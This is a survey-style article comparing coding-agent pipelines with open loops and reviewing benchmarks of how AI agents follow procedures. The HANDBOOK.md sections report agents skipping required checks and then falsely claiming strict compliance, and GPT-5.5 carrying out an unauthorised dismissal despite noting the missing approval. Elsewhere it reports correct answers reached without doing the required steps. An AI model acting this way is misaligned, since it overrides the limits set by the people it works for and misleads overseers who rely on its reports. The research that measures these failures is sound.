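Well-known coding agents of 2026, such as Claude Code and Codex, use an open loop. The procedures that people write for them increasingly concern what happens around that loop. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) calls such a procedure a loop specification. The specification states what starts the agent, its goal, how to check the result, when to stop, and what to remember between runs. For a bug, the goal might be that a failing test passes, and the agent would have to work out which files to read.

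Macedo examined 50 published templates by hand. Half of them rely mainly on a deterministic check, such as a test that passes or fails, and another fifth on a written rule that software can apply. In 22 percent, a model judges the result. Three quarters name the ways a run can end, so that running out of budget doesn't count as success. Macedo did not run the templates, so the findings show what people recommend but not how well it works.

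Reproduction and regression tests, which contributed most to Agentless's score after the patches themselves, fit easily into this arrangement. The prescribed search from files to functions to lines is gone. It is unclear how far this holds for the highest-scoring systems, because the companies that report those scores use unpublished harnesses.

### Pipelines as training scaffolds

Fixed pipelines are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. An open-ended agent may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether its patch works, so it is hard to know which steps helped. A pipeline divides the job into single questions, and software can score each answer immediately.

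In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a pipeline to teach a 72-billion-parameter model two roles, fixing bugs and writing tests. Training rewarded patches that passed the real tests, and tests that failed on the broken code but passed once the developers' fix was in place. In a pipeline that generated 40 patches and 40 tests per issue, the finished model solved 60.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, the best result for a fixed workflow at that time.

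Yang and colleagues then trained the model on 5,000 recorded runs of open-ended agents. Working as an agent with one attempt at each issue, it solved 48.6 percent, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The pipeline did about as well with one patch and one test, solving 48.0 percent, and its higher score of 60.4 percent came from extra attempts. Yang and colleagues regard the pipeline as a way to teach skills such as finding a bug and editing code, which the model can then use as an open-ended agent.

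At the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained smaller models with a simplified version of Agentless that searches only for files before writing a patch. Running code for every attempt had limited earlier projects to about 10,000 training issues, so they scored patches without running them:

- 1 if the patch matches the developers' patch
- 0 if it leaves the code as it was
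- −1 if software cannot parse it
- otherwise, the probability that another model gives to "yes" when asked whether the two patches do the same thing

The training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 39.6 to 43.1 percent. This kind of reward favours patches that resemble the developers' own, so it may undervalue correct fixes that are designed differently.

The follow-up, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), tested whether such training carries over to an open loop. After training in a pipeline, the new model's score rose from 41.9 to 44.3 percent in a simplified pipeline and from 49.8 to 50.8 percent in OpenHands, averaged over four runs. The gain in OpenHands is about five issues in 500, too small to support a firm conclusion. More strikingly, the model scored about eight points higher in the open loop than in the pipeline even before this training, the reverse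 of the 2024 ranking. The simplified pipeline might have done better with all of Agentless's stages, though. NVIDIA's researchers then continued the training inside OpenHands, with up to 200 turns per issue.

### Five harnesses with one model

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source harnesses, all running GPT-4o, on the 300 Lite issues to see how much a single pipeline or agent loop misses. Together the five solved 184 issues. The best harness solved 147, and only 52 issues were solved by all five.

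Hao and colleagues conclude that hand-made harnesses limit what a model can achieve. On their reading, GPT-4o could solve 37 issues that the best harness missed, because each harness leads the model to inspect different code and run different checks. Open-ended agents have this problem too, but it is worse for a fixed procedure, which takes every bug through the same steps.

Variation in a model's output from run to run is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap, and the analysis mentions no repeat runs. If one harness fixes a particular bug 80 percent of the time, five runs of it would all succeed only 33 percent of the time. A small overlap is therefore expected even when the design stays the same.

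*Nemotron-Cascade 2* shows roughly how large this effect can be. Its model solved 49.8 percent of issues in an average OpenHands run, but 64.2 percent at least once in four runs. Repeated runs with one harness thus added about 14 percentage points. In the comparison by Hao and colleagues, going from the best harness to all five added about 12. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the models and issues differed, but chance could plausibly account for most of the 37 issues.

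A fixed pipeline doesn't remove this variation. Li and colleagues ran PatchPilot and OpenHands three times each with GPT-4o on 45 issues that both had solved before. PatchPilot solved 30, 32 and 35, and OpenHands solved 15, 20 and 21. They describe PatchPilot's fixed pipeline as more stable, but the spreads are similar and three runs are too few to establish that. PatchPilot's higher average is much clearer.

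Chance is less likely to explain why some harnesses did better overall. The best harness in the ReCreate comparison solved 147 issues, while the other four solved between 102 and 119 each, so design evidently mattered. To test whether the designs also complement one another, someone would have to run the best harness five times and see whether it reached the combined total of 184 by itself.

Even if the designs complement one another, a developer can't just collect the 184, because they still need a way to pick the right patch for each issue without seeing the hidden tests. Agentless lost 30 correct patches at the selection stage.

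Hao and colleagues propose having an agent improve the harness by reading records of earlier runs. In one record, the agent had saved its changes in a way that left the submitted patch empty. Telling it to check the patch before submitting raised the success rate by more than two percentage points. For Django, a large web framework, their system began with a prompt that recommended five steps: locate, analyse, implement, verify and submit. The improved prompt kept all five and recommended two more, understanding the issue and validating the fix. New tools were added to support the longer procedure.

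### What the leaderboard mixes together

Between 2024 and 2026, published scores on SWE-bench Verified roughly doubled, while the top systems moved from pipelines to open loops. The scores alone cannot establish that open loops are better, because at least three things changed over the same period and a leaderboard records only their combined effect.

Models improved in general. Mini-SWE-agent's score rose from 52.8 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8 percent with Opus 4.5, and its harness is too simple to explain much of the gain. Harnesses improved as well. SWE-agent first scored 33.6 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and later scored 49.0 percent with added tools, but even these scores aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic had updated the model in between without changing its name.

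Companies also began to train models inside agent loops, as NVIDIA did with OpenHands. Over thousands of practice runs in an open loop, a model learns when to search, when to run the tests and when to stop. Agentless did not leave these decisions to GPT-4o because models made them badly. If a pipeline now does worse than a loop, it may be because the model was trained in a loop and not in a pipeline. Anthropic and OpenAI publish little about how they train their leading models, so outsiders can't say how much of the rise comes from such training.

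The AgentSPEX test comes closest to separating the effect of structure from that of the model. An enforced workflow and mini-SWE-agent scored almost the same with Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the choice between them makes little difference for a strong model on this benchmark. A fuller test would run a current model through Agentless and through a minimal loop, with the same number of attempts and the same tests for choosing among the patches. It would also need newer bugs than those in SWE-bench and a model whose training had not favoured either arrangement.

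## Benchmarks of how well models follow a procedure they are given

Researchers have built benchmarks that give a model a procedure and a case, and test whether it handles the case as the procedure requires. They built them because a bank or clinic that writes an SOP usually cares about the steps an agent takes as well as the result, whereas SWE-bench grades only the finished patch. Most of these benchmarks supply the procedure as text, so the scores indicate how far a company can rely on an advisory procedure.

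### How researchers build the tests

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), from Amazon, tests agents on SOPs for jobs such as registering patients or inspecting aircraft. Experts draft each SOP. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rewrites it and generates the cases, the tools and the code behind them, and the experts check the results. The tools are mocks that look up each call's result for that case in the dataset, so every agent sees the same results and no mistake affects a real hospital. Software compares the agent's final output with the known answer for each case.

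Real SOPs omit a lot of detail. Nandi and colleagues cite one from a Texas health science centre that requires staff to verify a patient's insurance in two separate steps, without explaining how to do it or why it must be done twice. Experienced staff presumably know. SOP-Bench keeps some of this ambiguity and adds other difficulties. Claude was prompted to rewrite the SOPs with heavy jargon, cross-references and extra complexity, and some procedures come with tools that the agent doesn't need. The benchmark's SOPs may therefore be hard in ways that real ones are not. They are also short, averaging 1,394 tokens.

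SOP-Maze is closer to company practice, with 397 cases from 23 real business procedures. But Nandi and colleagues point out that it lacks the tools and reference data needed to test an agent that has to take actions.

### One patient in SOP-Bench

The patient-intake SOP has six tools. One sample patient is a 51-year-old man insured by United, a former smoker who drinks heavily and doesn't exercise. An agent should handle him roughly as follows:

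1. **Insurance.** It checks his cover, and the stored result is "valid".
2. **Prescriptions.** It checks whether his insurance also covers medicines.
3. **Lifestyle risk.** The SOP gives 1 point for former smoking, 3 for heavy drinking and 2 for no exercise, a total of 6 out of a possible 7. The agent passes the three habits to a tool named `calculateLifestyleRisk`, which returns a risk level.
4. **Overall risk.** It combines lifestyle with surgical history and chronic conditions. The stored result is "high".
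5. **Pharmacy.** It checks that his preferred pharmacy belongs to the network.
6. **Registration.** It decides whether to register him. The correct answer is "failure".

To pass, the agent must report all six results correctly. The last one is ambiguous because the SOP requires the agent to assess whether the overall risk level is compatible with registration but doesn't specify which levels are. A new employee would probably ask someone. Another sample patient, with 5 lifestyle points and a medium overall risk, is registered successfully.

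Even so, nine of the 17 combinations of model and agent design with published scores got every patient right, including one using Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024. The tools' results probably supply the rule that the text leaves out.

### Scores on SOP-Bench

Amazon tested one agent that uses the model's built-in function calling for up to ten rounds and another that runs a ReAct loop for up to 15. In the June 2025 version of the benchmark, the function-calling agent averaged 27 percent and the ReAct agent 48 percent. The 2026 version has 2,411 cases in 12 domains. Its best averages were 68 percent for function calling and 72 percent for ReAct, both with Claude Opus 4. The rise isn't a measure of progress, because both the models and the cases changed between versions.

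The averages hide large differences between procedures. The table gives the percentage of cases correct in the 2026 version for some of them:

| Procedure | Opus 4, ReAct | Opus 4.5, ReAct | Opus 4.5, function calling | Best result of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient intake | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting sellers' emails | 98 | 92 | 98 | 99 |
| Aircraft inspection | 97 | 97 | 23 | 99 |
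| Dangerous goods | 83 | 76 | 69 | 87 |
| Detecting fake web traffic | 60 | 12 | 35 | 86 |
| Customer service | 56 | 52 | 71 | 79 |
| Content flagging | 27 | 37 | 37 | 60 |
| Video annotation | 38 | 28 | 52 | 58 |
| Business verification | 31 | 58 | 34 | 58 |
| **Average of all 13 procedures** | 72 | 68 | 67 | |

Nandi and colleagues warn that a newer model can do worse than an older one. Their main example compares Claude Opus 4, which scored 72.4 percent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 63.3 percent, but Sonnet is the cheaper line of models. Opus 4.5 scored only about four points lower than Opus 4, and almost all of that drop came from the procedure for detecting fake web traffic. On the other 12 procedures, Opus 4 averaged 73.4 percent and Opus 4.5 averaged 72.9. The warning still matters to a company that runs the fake-traffic procedure, since upgrading from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 would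 have cut its success rate from 60 to 12 percent.

The agent design could matter more than the model. Given the same SOP, Opus 4.5 got 97 percent of aircraft inspections right in the ReAct loop and 23 percent with function calling. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model can't follow the procedure.

SOP-Bench has an easier and a harder version of an SOP for catching people who abuse referral rewards. The harder one has 12 decision points and seven possible penalties. In the ReAct loop, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 53 percent on the easier version to 6 percent on the harder one, but Opus 4 only fell from 97 to 96 percent, so branching alone did not make the procedure hard for the stronger model.

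Unneeded tools lowered the accuracy of a fairly strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It annotated 21 percent of videos correctly with 26 tools available, and 37 percent when Amazon removed the 20 that the job didn't require. This supports frameworks like SOP-Agent, which offer only the tools that fit the current step.

### SOPBench and the order of checks

SOPBench, a separate benchmark despite its name, comes from the University of California, Santa Barbara. Its first version, *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), states each rule twice, in English for the agent and in code as an answer key. For example, to book a driving test, a user must be at least 16, be eligible for the test and ask for a valid time. A language model generates cases that vary which of these conditions are true, and the agent should book the test only when all three are.

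A run has to pass three checks:

- The agent took no action whose conditions were unmet.
- The database ended in the same state as it would under the coded rules.
- The agent made every required check before acting.

The third check catches an agent that books the test without looking up the user's age, even when the booking happens to be correct. In the refund procedure, it would catch an agent that made the correct payment without opening the policy.

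On the first version's 663 cases, GPT-4o passed 69 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49 percent and Llama 3.1 70B 31 percent. Reasoning models did better in healthcare, the only domain where Li and colleagues ran them. OpenAI's o1 passed 92 percent of the healthcare cases, compared with 74 percent for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's healthcare score fell as low as 25 percent when Li and colleagues made the rules harder or had the simulated user argue for an exception.

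The later version, *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), has 167 tools in seven customer-service domains. In July 2026 Yu and colleagues ran two newer models, neither among the strongest of its time, on 125 of the benchmark's banking cases, using the official text of the rules. Qwen3.7-Plus passed 86 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 70 percent. The best configurations on the official leaderboard, one of which uses GPT-4o, pass 82 percent of the same cases, though the simulated customer and the limits on conversation length differ. The agent should refuse the request in 86 of the 125 cases, so the overall score depends more on refusing correctly than on completing requests.

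### Prose, code and flowcharts

Some benchmarks vary the format of the procedure. FlowBench (2024) presents workflows as prose, code or flowcharts. τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, provides its telecom policy both in its original form and rewritten as a workflow.

Yu and colleagues made a more recent comparison, between SOPBench's official prose and a version that they had translated into pseudo-code. Both were advisory, and the model saw the whole text throughout:

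| Model | Prose | Pseudo-code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% |

The pseudo-code helped some models a great deal and did no significant harm to any. But it also contains more information than the prose. It names the tool that can verify each rule, and it puts steps such as logging in before the checks that depend on them. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the content from the format, and found that the effect of the code format depends on the model, with one weak model doing worse. A company should probably start by adding the missing details to its SOP, whatever its format.

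### Company handbooks of up to 124 pages

In the benchmarks above, the procedure describes the job. Employees more often get a request that doesn't mention the procedure, and have to know which rules apply. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) contains 65 tasks of this kind, built at Surge AI, a company that publishes tests of AI models. Each task places the agent in a fictional company with files, email, chat and other office software, and gives it a short request, such as to deal with the day's unread emails. The agent must find and read the rules in a handbook of 20 to 124 pages.

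Panavas and colleagues object that the policies in τ-bench and τ²-bench are a few pages long and are the same for every task in a domain. A model could learn a shared policy from repeated exposure instead of reading it. In HANDBOOK.md, each task has its own version of the handbook, with different rules on matters such as who may approve a dismissal or how long a laboratory result stays valid.

In one task, a university employee asks the agent to schedule exit interviews for departing staff. The agent has to use the 41-page SOP and a list of tickets to work out who needs one, then find times in a calendar that already has 283 events. The SOP's author has changed some of the rules by email, and the request says that her email takes priority. A fixed workflow built from the SOP alone would get this wrong because it would miss those changes.

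Software grades the final state of the company's systems, without using a model as a judge. In the exit-interview task, three interviews must appear at exact times, and nothing else may change. An agent that booked all three correctly and then emailed the employees to confirm would fail, because the mailbox must still contain exactly seven messages. Across the benchmark, 592 criteria specify what the agent must do and 232 specify what it must not do. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task.

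Scores on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* have risen quickly. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 21.9 percent of runs, and in July Claude Fable 5 passed 36.2 percent. By late November, Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were tied at 52.3 percent, according to the accompanying leaderboards. Earlier that month Surge AI listed Grok 4.7 at 44.0 percent and Gemini 4 Argon at 36.6 percent. Surge AI has published all the tasks and graders in a form that developers can also use for training, so some of the improvement may come from training on the test itself.

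Many failed runs miss only one criterion. If graders allowed one miss per run, Opus 4.8's score would rise from 21.9 to about 46 percent. Panavas and colleagues argue against this leniency because the missed criterion is often an approval or a hold. For example, a refund agent could complete seven of eight steps and miss only the supervisor's approval.

HANDBOOK.md is therefore far from solved, though parts of SOP-Bench nearly are. Models from 2025 or earlier reached at least 95 percent on patient intake, emails, aircraft inspection, video classification and both versions of the referral procedure. The best results for content flagging, video annotation and business verification were 60 percent or less, but the newest model in those tests was Opus 4.5, and models from late 2026 might do much better. Neither benchmark includes a pass rate for human employees, so the 52 percent on HANDBOOK.md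 can't be compared with the performance of ordinary office workers.

### How runs go wrong

Panavas and colleagues read failed runs and describe recurring patterns, though they don't count how often each occurs. The simplest pattern is a skipped step. One handbook requires laboratory results from the past six months before the agent asks an insurer to approve a drug. The result on file was one day too old, and its date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash never opened the file, but it sent the request and reported that it had followed the SOP strictly.

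In other runs, the model performs the required check but then does the wrong thing. One handbook allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal, and the inbox contains a dismissal order from a vice president who isn't one of them. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one run, at its highest reasoning setting, it searched for written authorisation from the two people, noted that there was none, and carried out the dismissal anyway.

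A model can also take the wrong branch because it misreads a fact. Opus 4.8 had to confirm that a manager had approved a $7,500 accounting item. It found an approval message and looked up the sender, who was the junior analyst responsible for the expense. Then, in its reasoning, it mistook the analyst for the company's financial controller and cleared the item. In the refund procedure, this would be like accepting approval from the employee who proposed the refund.

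A wrong parameter is sometimes easier for software to catch. The lifestyle tool in SOP-Bench lists "Never", "Former" and "Current" as the values for smoking. Software that enforced this list would reject "ex-smoker" but accept "Never" for a patient who had given up, making the risk score one point too low. SOP-Bench's published scores don't separate wrong parameters from wrong tools or wrong branches, and Nandi and colleagues leave measuring these errors separately to later research.

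The evidence that models lose rules in long texts is inconclusive. Panavas and colleagues believe that the handbook's influence fades as a run goes on, but they also note that failing models often quote the sections they have broken, which suggests that the models found the rule and failed to apply it. Nandi and colleagues also suspect that length lowers scores, because the average was 28 percent on the longest SOP and 84 percent on a shorter one with more decision points. But the longest SOP also came with 26 tools, and reducing the number of tools alone improved Sonnet 4.5's score. A test of length alone would need to add irrelevant pages to a procedure and leave the rest unchanged.

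A higher reasoning setting doesn't reliably help models follow procedures. On HANDBOOK.md, it raised Opus 4.8's score by three points, made no difference to GPT-5.5's and lowered GLM 5.2's by almost three.

Nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. A busy manager who reads only the agent's summary could therefore miss the failure. These false statements also weaken step-level delivery, which relies on the model's own reports. Panavas and colleagues recommend that software outside the model enforce the hardest rules by blocking tool calls that break them.

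### Correct answers without the procedure

A test that grades only the answer can't show whether the agent followed the procedure. SOP-Bench's ReAct agent must use at least one tool before it answers, but the score doesn't depend on how many of the other steps it performed. The easier referral procedure ends in one of three decisions, so an agent that guessed at random would be right a third of the time.

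Some of the results look suspicious for this reason. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, had the top score for video annotation, 58 percent, and took an average of three seconds per case. Opus 4 took 74 seconds and scored 38 percent. GPT-OSS-120B may have run on faster hardware or skipped most of the work, and the score doesn't show which. Controlled experiments have since measured how often a correct answer comes from a run that did not follow the procedure.

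HANDBOOK.md has a milder form of this weakness because it checks the final state of the company, not the steps that led there. An agent could correctly withhold a payment without having made the check that justified it. Passing by luck is less likely, though, because the agent must meet every criterion, and an average task has about 13. Only SOPBench's third check directly tests whether the agent completed the required verification before acting.

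### When following the procedure costs marks

Defects in a benchmark can make a faithful agent look worse than it is. Yu and colleagues identified nine SOPBench banking cases that no model on the official leaderboard had passed. The cases involve three kinds of request, and replaying the simulator confirmed faults in two of those kinds. In all nine cases, the agent should carry out the request. They make up nearly a fifth of such cases in the banking domain, so the faults would mainly penalize agents that did the checks properly and then acted. If all nine are impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 93 percent.

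SOP-Bench has flaws as well, including a defective warehouse domain. In the patient-intake procedure, the lifestyle tool's specification requires a nine-digit patient number, but the sample patients have six-digit numbers. The mock tool evidently accepts them, since several models scored 100 percent. But the function-calling agent's prompt includes an instruction to halt if a request doesn't fit the SOP. An agent that noticed the mismatch and stopped to report it would fail the case, even though a clinic would want it to stop.

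Panavas and colleagues tried to keep unfair criteria out of HANDBOOK.md by running models on each task repeatedly and revising any criterion that a correct reading of the handbook could not satisfy. This should remove many of them, although it depends on the reviewers having read a long handbook correctly.

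## Experiments that change only how the procedure reaches the model

When an agent does badly on a procedure, the cause may be the SOP's wording, the model, or how the model receives the SOP. Several experiments from 2026 keep the wording and the model the same and change only the delivery. Some also count how many correct answers came from runs that skipped the procedure.

### One SOP, delivered whole or step by step

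Schabert and Peters took 13 procedures from SOP-Bench, Amazon's set of industrial SOPs, and gave each one to four open-weight models under two conditions. In one, the whole SOP was in the system prompt, and in the other, a server released the steps one at a time. The models were the small Ministral 3 8B, the large DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5, and Kimi K2.5, which they class as a frontier model. They ran 15,475 trials in July and August 2026.

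For each case, Schabert and Peters compared the tools that the model called, *C*, with the tools that the procedure led them to expect, *N*:

coverage = |*C* ∩ *N*| / |*N*|

A run counts as adherent if its coverage is at least half. A grounded answer is a correct answer from an adherent run. Path consistency is the share of adherent runs that follow the most common sequence of tool calls. The table covers 12 of the procedures and omits the video-annotation SOP, whose branches vary too much for this measure. Each pair of figures gives the result with the whole SOP first and with step-level delivery second.

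| Model | Adherence | Path consistency | Grounded answers | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Every model followed the procedure more often when given it in steps. The share of trials in which a model answered correctly without following the procedure fell from 2.1–4.5 percent to 0.2–0.3 percent.

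These ungrounded answers were concentrated in one domain, business verification, where an agent has to check a company before the firm deals with it. With the whole SOP in the prompt, 31 to 49 percent of correct answers in this domain were ungrounded, depending on the model. Kimi got 71 of the 90 cases right, but in 34 of those it had not done the prescribed checks. A bank legally required to make the checks could not use those 34 answers, even though they were correct.

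Step-level delivery raised Kimi's grounded answers in this domain from 37 to 54. DeepSeek's grounded answers barely changed, from 37 to 35, but its total of correct answers fell from 73 to 35 because it no longer reached correct answers through shortcuts.

Ministral is the only model whose grounded accuracy clearly rose, by 6.5 points. Its overall accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be chance. So the gain in grounded accuracy came mostly from Ministral doing the required work in more of the cases it got right.

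Path consistency improved less reliably than adherence, and only DeepSeek's and GLM's gains were statistically significant. On the dangerous-goods procedure, which is a straight sequence, GLM went from six different tool sequences to one, so a supervisor could predict its next run. But on video classification, Ministral went from 44 sequences to 85.

The wording of the SOP mattered more than how it was delivered. In a preliminary study with DeepSeek, Schabert and Peters compared Amazon's original SOPs with their rewrites, which name the exact tool for each step, state the decision thresholds and cover the edge cases. With the SOP in the prompt, rewriting it raised accuracy from 60.8 to 82.6 percent. Delivering the rewritten SOP in steps gave 78.0 percent. Rewriting also raised the share of correct answers that were ungrounded from 0.3 to 5.1 percent, probably because explicit rules make it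 easier to infer the answer without calling the tools.

### What the adherence test can miss

Calling half the expected tools is a low bar for counting an answer as grounded. Suppose the refund procedure uses five tools, one each to look up the order, look up the policy, ask the supervisor, pay, and write to the customer. An agent that paid a valid $900 claim without asking the supervisor but used the other four tools would have a coverage of 0.8, so its answer would count as grounded. The test also ignores the order of the calls and the values passed to them, so an agent could issue the payment before looking up the policy and still meet the threshold.

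Requiring every expected tool reverses the result for two models, with step-level delivery lowering GLM's adherence from 87 to 84 percent and Kimi's from 89 to 83 percent. Schabert and Peters chose the looser test because some cases need fewer tools, and SOP-Bench doesn't list which ones each case needs. When they tried to derive such a list from correct runs, it favored whichever delivery method those runs had used, whole SOP or step-level, by a similar margin. The drop in ungrounded answers held for Ministral under every definition they tried, but for the three larger models it depends on the definition.

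The design also accounts for part of the drop, since a model that can't see the later steps can't jump to the answer. It could still have falsely reported completing steps, but the low ungrounded rate suggests that these models rarely did so throughout a run. By contrast, many agents in HANDBOOK.md falsely stated that they had followed the rules.

Some other features of the experiment favoured step-level delivery. The steps included guidance that the prompt version lacked, such as an instruction to treat an empty tool result as a success. Schabert and Peters also corrected several SOPs before the main trials, using only records from step-level runs on the same cases they later used for the test. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the effect comes from hiding later steps and how much from shorter, better-tested instructions.

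### Losses on procedures that branch

The effect of step-level delivery varied widely between procedures. Averaged over the four models, it raised grounded accuracy by 39.8 points on the procedure for detecting fake web traffic, where DeepSeek went from 9 to 68 percent. It lowered grounded accuracy by 14.0 points on the harder procedure for catching referral abuse and by 21.6 points on video classification, and all four models did worse on both.

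The losses are largest for decision trees. A model with the whole text can see that two conditions overlap, or that a later rule makes an exception to an earlier one. With step-level delivery, the model still has to choose the branch itself, but it must judge a condition before it has seen the alternatives. In a trial run of the customer-service SOP, for example, the condition for escalating a complaint came before the condition for treating it as resolved. Models that received the SOP in steps matched the escalation rule and stopped there, and they scored 14 points lower than models with the whole text.

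These losses occurred because the models gave more wrong answers, not because of how adherence was measured. Schabert and Peters had to estimate the expected tools for video classification from correct runs with the whole SOP, which could have counted against step-level runs. But hardly any correct step-level answers failed the adherence test in any domain, too few to account for a difference of 21.6 points.

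Among adherent runs, accuracy fell for every model, by 5.6 to 9.6 points. Schabert and Peters attribute this to hard cases that a model would previously have abandoned or guessed, and that now count as adherent. Losing sight of later steps would have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

### The step record as an audit trail

In the customer-service trial, failed runs could be traced to the two steps that contained the decision tree, because step-level delivery leaves records. In less than a minute, an AI agent read the records and moved the test for a resolved complaint ahead of the test for escalation. The gap between the two delivery methods then shrank from 14 points to 4. Without the records, someone would have had to read hundreds of conversations to find the fault.

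This kind of repair matters because models tend to follow bad instructions. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) gave frontier models workflows that were wrong for the task, and performance fell in all twelve pairings of model and task, by 2.3 to 43.3 points. De Treville and colleagues made accuracy a condition for good factory procedures. Accuracy matters at least as much here, because a model that sees one step at a time can't check that step against the rest of the SOP.

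The records also exposed the defect in SOP-Bench's warehouse procedure. One tool is supposed to check whether the barcode on a package matches the order, but it bases its answer on whether the purchase-order number is even. The benchmark's answer key uses separately generated values, which disagree with the tool in 62 of the 150 cases, so an agent that relied on the tool could score at most 58.7 percent. DeepSeek scored 45 percent with step-level delivery and 57 percent with the whole SOP. The whole-SOP score was higher because DeepSeek departed from the procedure, ignoring the tool and reading the barcode result from a column in the input data. Schabert and Peters left this procedure out of their main results.

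However, a step record is largely the model's own account of its work. Schabert and Peters instead measured adherence with a separate software log of the tool calls. An auditor would need the same log, because the conversation alone might look in order even when the agent has skipped a required action. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 airline cases that GPT-5 had officially passed but that a model acting as a judge had flagged for breaking the procedure, and confirmed violations in 30. In seven, the customer had agreed to a transfer or cancellation but the agent never made the tool call.

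The log also needs protection. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tools for recording what agents do, the published descriptions of these tools don't mention signatures or any other way to detect tampering, so a regulator would have to trust the company that kept the log.

### What step-level delivery costs

Step-level delivery cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much per run and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long. The software resent the growing conversation to the model at every step and did not use caching, which would have let the provider reuse text it had already processed.

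Schabert and Peters point out that with step-level delivery, Ministral cost about 1.5 cents per grounded answer and Kimi cost three and a half times as much. But a company can use Kimi without step-level delivery, and with the whole SOP in its prompt, Kimi cost about 2.5 cents per grounded answer and gave far more of them. For a company that starts with Ministral and the whole SOP, each additional grounded answer costs about ten cents if it switches to step-level delivery, and about seven cents if it keeps the whole SOP and switches to Kimi. At these prices, step-level delivery is a rather expensive way to improve accuracy, so the case for it rests on the record and on adherence.

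### A program shown one part at a time

Yu and colleagues also varied how the model receives the procedure, using the customer-service benchmark SOPBench. Rewriting the benchmark's rules as pseudo-code raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's banking score from 70.4 to 86.4 percent. When they showed the model only the active frame, the part of the program it was working on, the score rose to 92.8 percent.

In the frame for a credit card application, for example, the model must collect the customer's username, assets and income, then call a subroutine that checks the username. The model then sees only the subroutine, which lists the tools that can make the check and requires a verdict and an excerpt from the tool's result. The software then restores the original frame with the verdict filled in, and the model either refuses the request or submits the application. A log records each move, so a skipped check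 shows up as a missing verdict.

The effect depended heavily on the model. In the last two columns of this table, the first figure is for the whole program and the second for one frame at a time:

| Model | Whole program | One frame at a time | Requests to carry out (39) | Requests to refuse (86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.4% | 92.8% | 71.8% → 76.9% | 93.0% → 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 88.8% | 61.5% → 69.2% | 96.5% → 97.7% |
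| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6% | 84.0% | 61.5% → 71.8% | 90.7% → 89.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 86.4% | 85.6% | 64.1% → 64.1% | 96.5% → 95.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.8% | 54.4% | 46.2% → 10.3% | 79.1% → 74.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.2% | 48.8% | 69.2% → 23.1% | 77.9% → 60.5% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed eight more of the 125 cases than it did with the whole program, six of them requests that it now correctly refused. The evidence from all seven of the benchmark's domains is stronger. There, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 58 cases that it had failed with the whole program and failed 19 that it had passed, while Qwen3.7-Plus gained 75 and lost 31. Qwen2.5-7B, tested in six domains, gained 59 and lost 237.

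To test whether the rest of the program needs to be hidden, Yu and colleagues also tried a version that showed the active frame above the complete program. Across 819 cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 88.2 percent with the plain program, 91.0 percent with this version and 92.9 percent with the active frame alone. More than half of the gain therefore came from pointing the model to the right place. A company that worries about hiding later steps from its agent can keep them visible and still get most of the benefit, at least with a strong model.

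Showing the model less text at a time did not save money. In a banking case, showing one frame at a time used about 169,000 prompt tokens, compared with 86,000 for showing the whole program, because the model needed many more calls to work through the frames.

### Why the two studies disagree about small models

Two findings about giving models a procedure in pieces conflict less than they appear to. Schabert and Peters found that a small model benefited most from this approach, whereas the two weakest models in the study by Yu and colleagues did much worse with it.

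Some of the difference comes from the scoring. SOPBench can fail a run for making unnecessary calls, while the adherence test Schabert and Peters used ignores them. GPT-4o-mini often kept checking things after it had done what the customer wanted. In 19 of its 64 failures, it reached the right outcome and broke no rules, and only the sequence of calls was wrong. If these count as passes, its score rises from 48.8 to 64.0 percent, still well below the 75.2 percent it scored with the whole program.

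The type of procedure matters too. Ministral gained on average, but its grounded accuracy fell from 60 to 38 percent on the harder referral procedure and from 60 to 44 percent on video classification. SOPBench's rules are trees of conditions, closer to these procedures than to a checklist. Both studies therefore found that a small model does worse when it must work through a branching procedure piece by piece.

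The models also differ in age. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B date from 2024, and Ministral 3 came out more than a year later.

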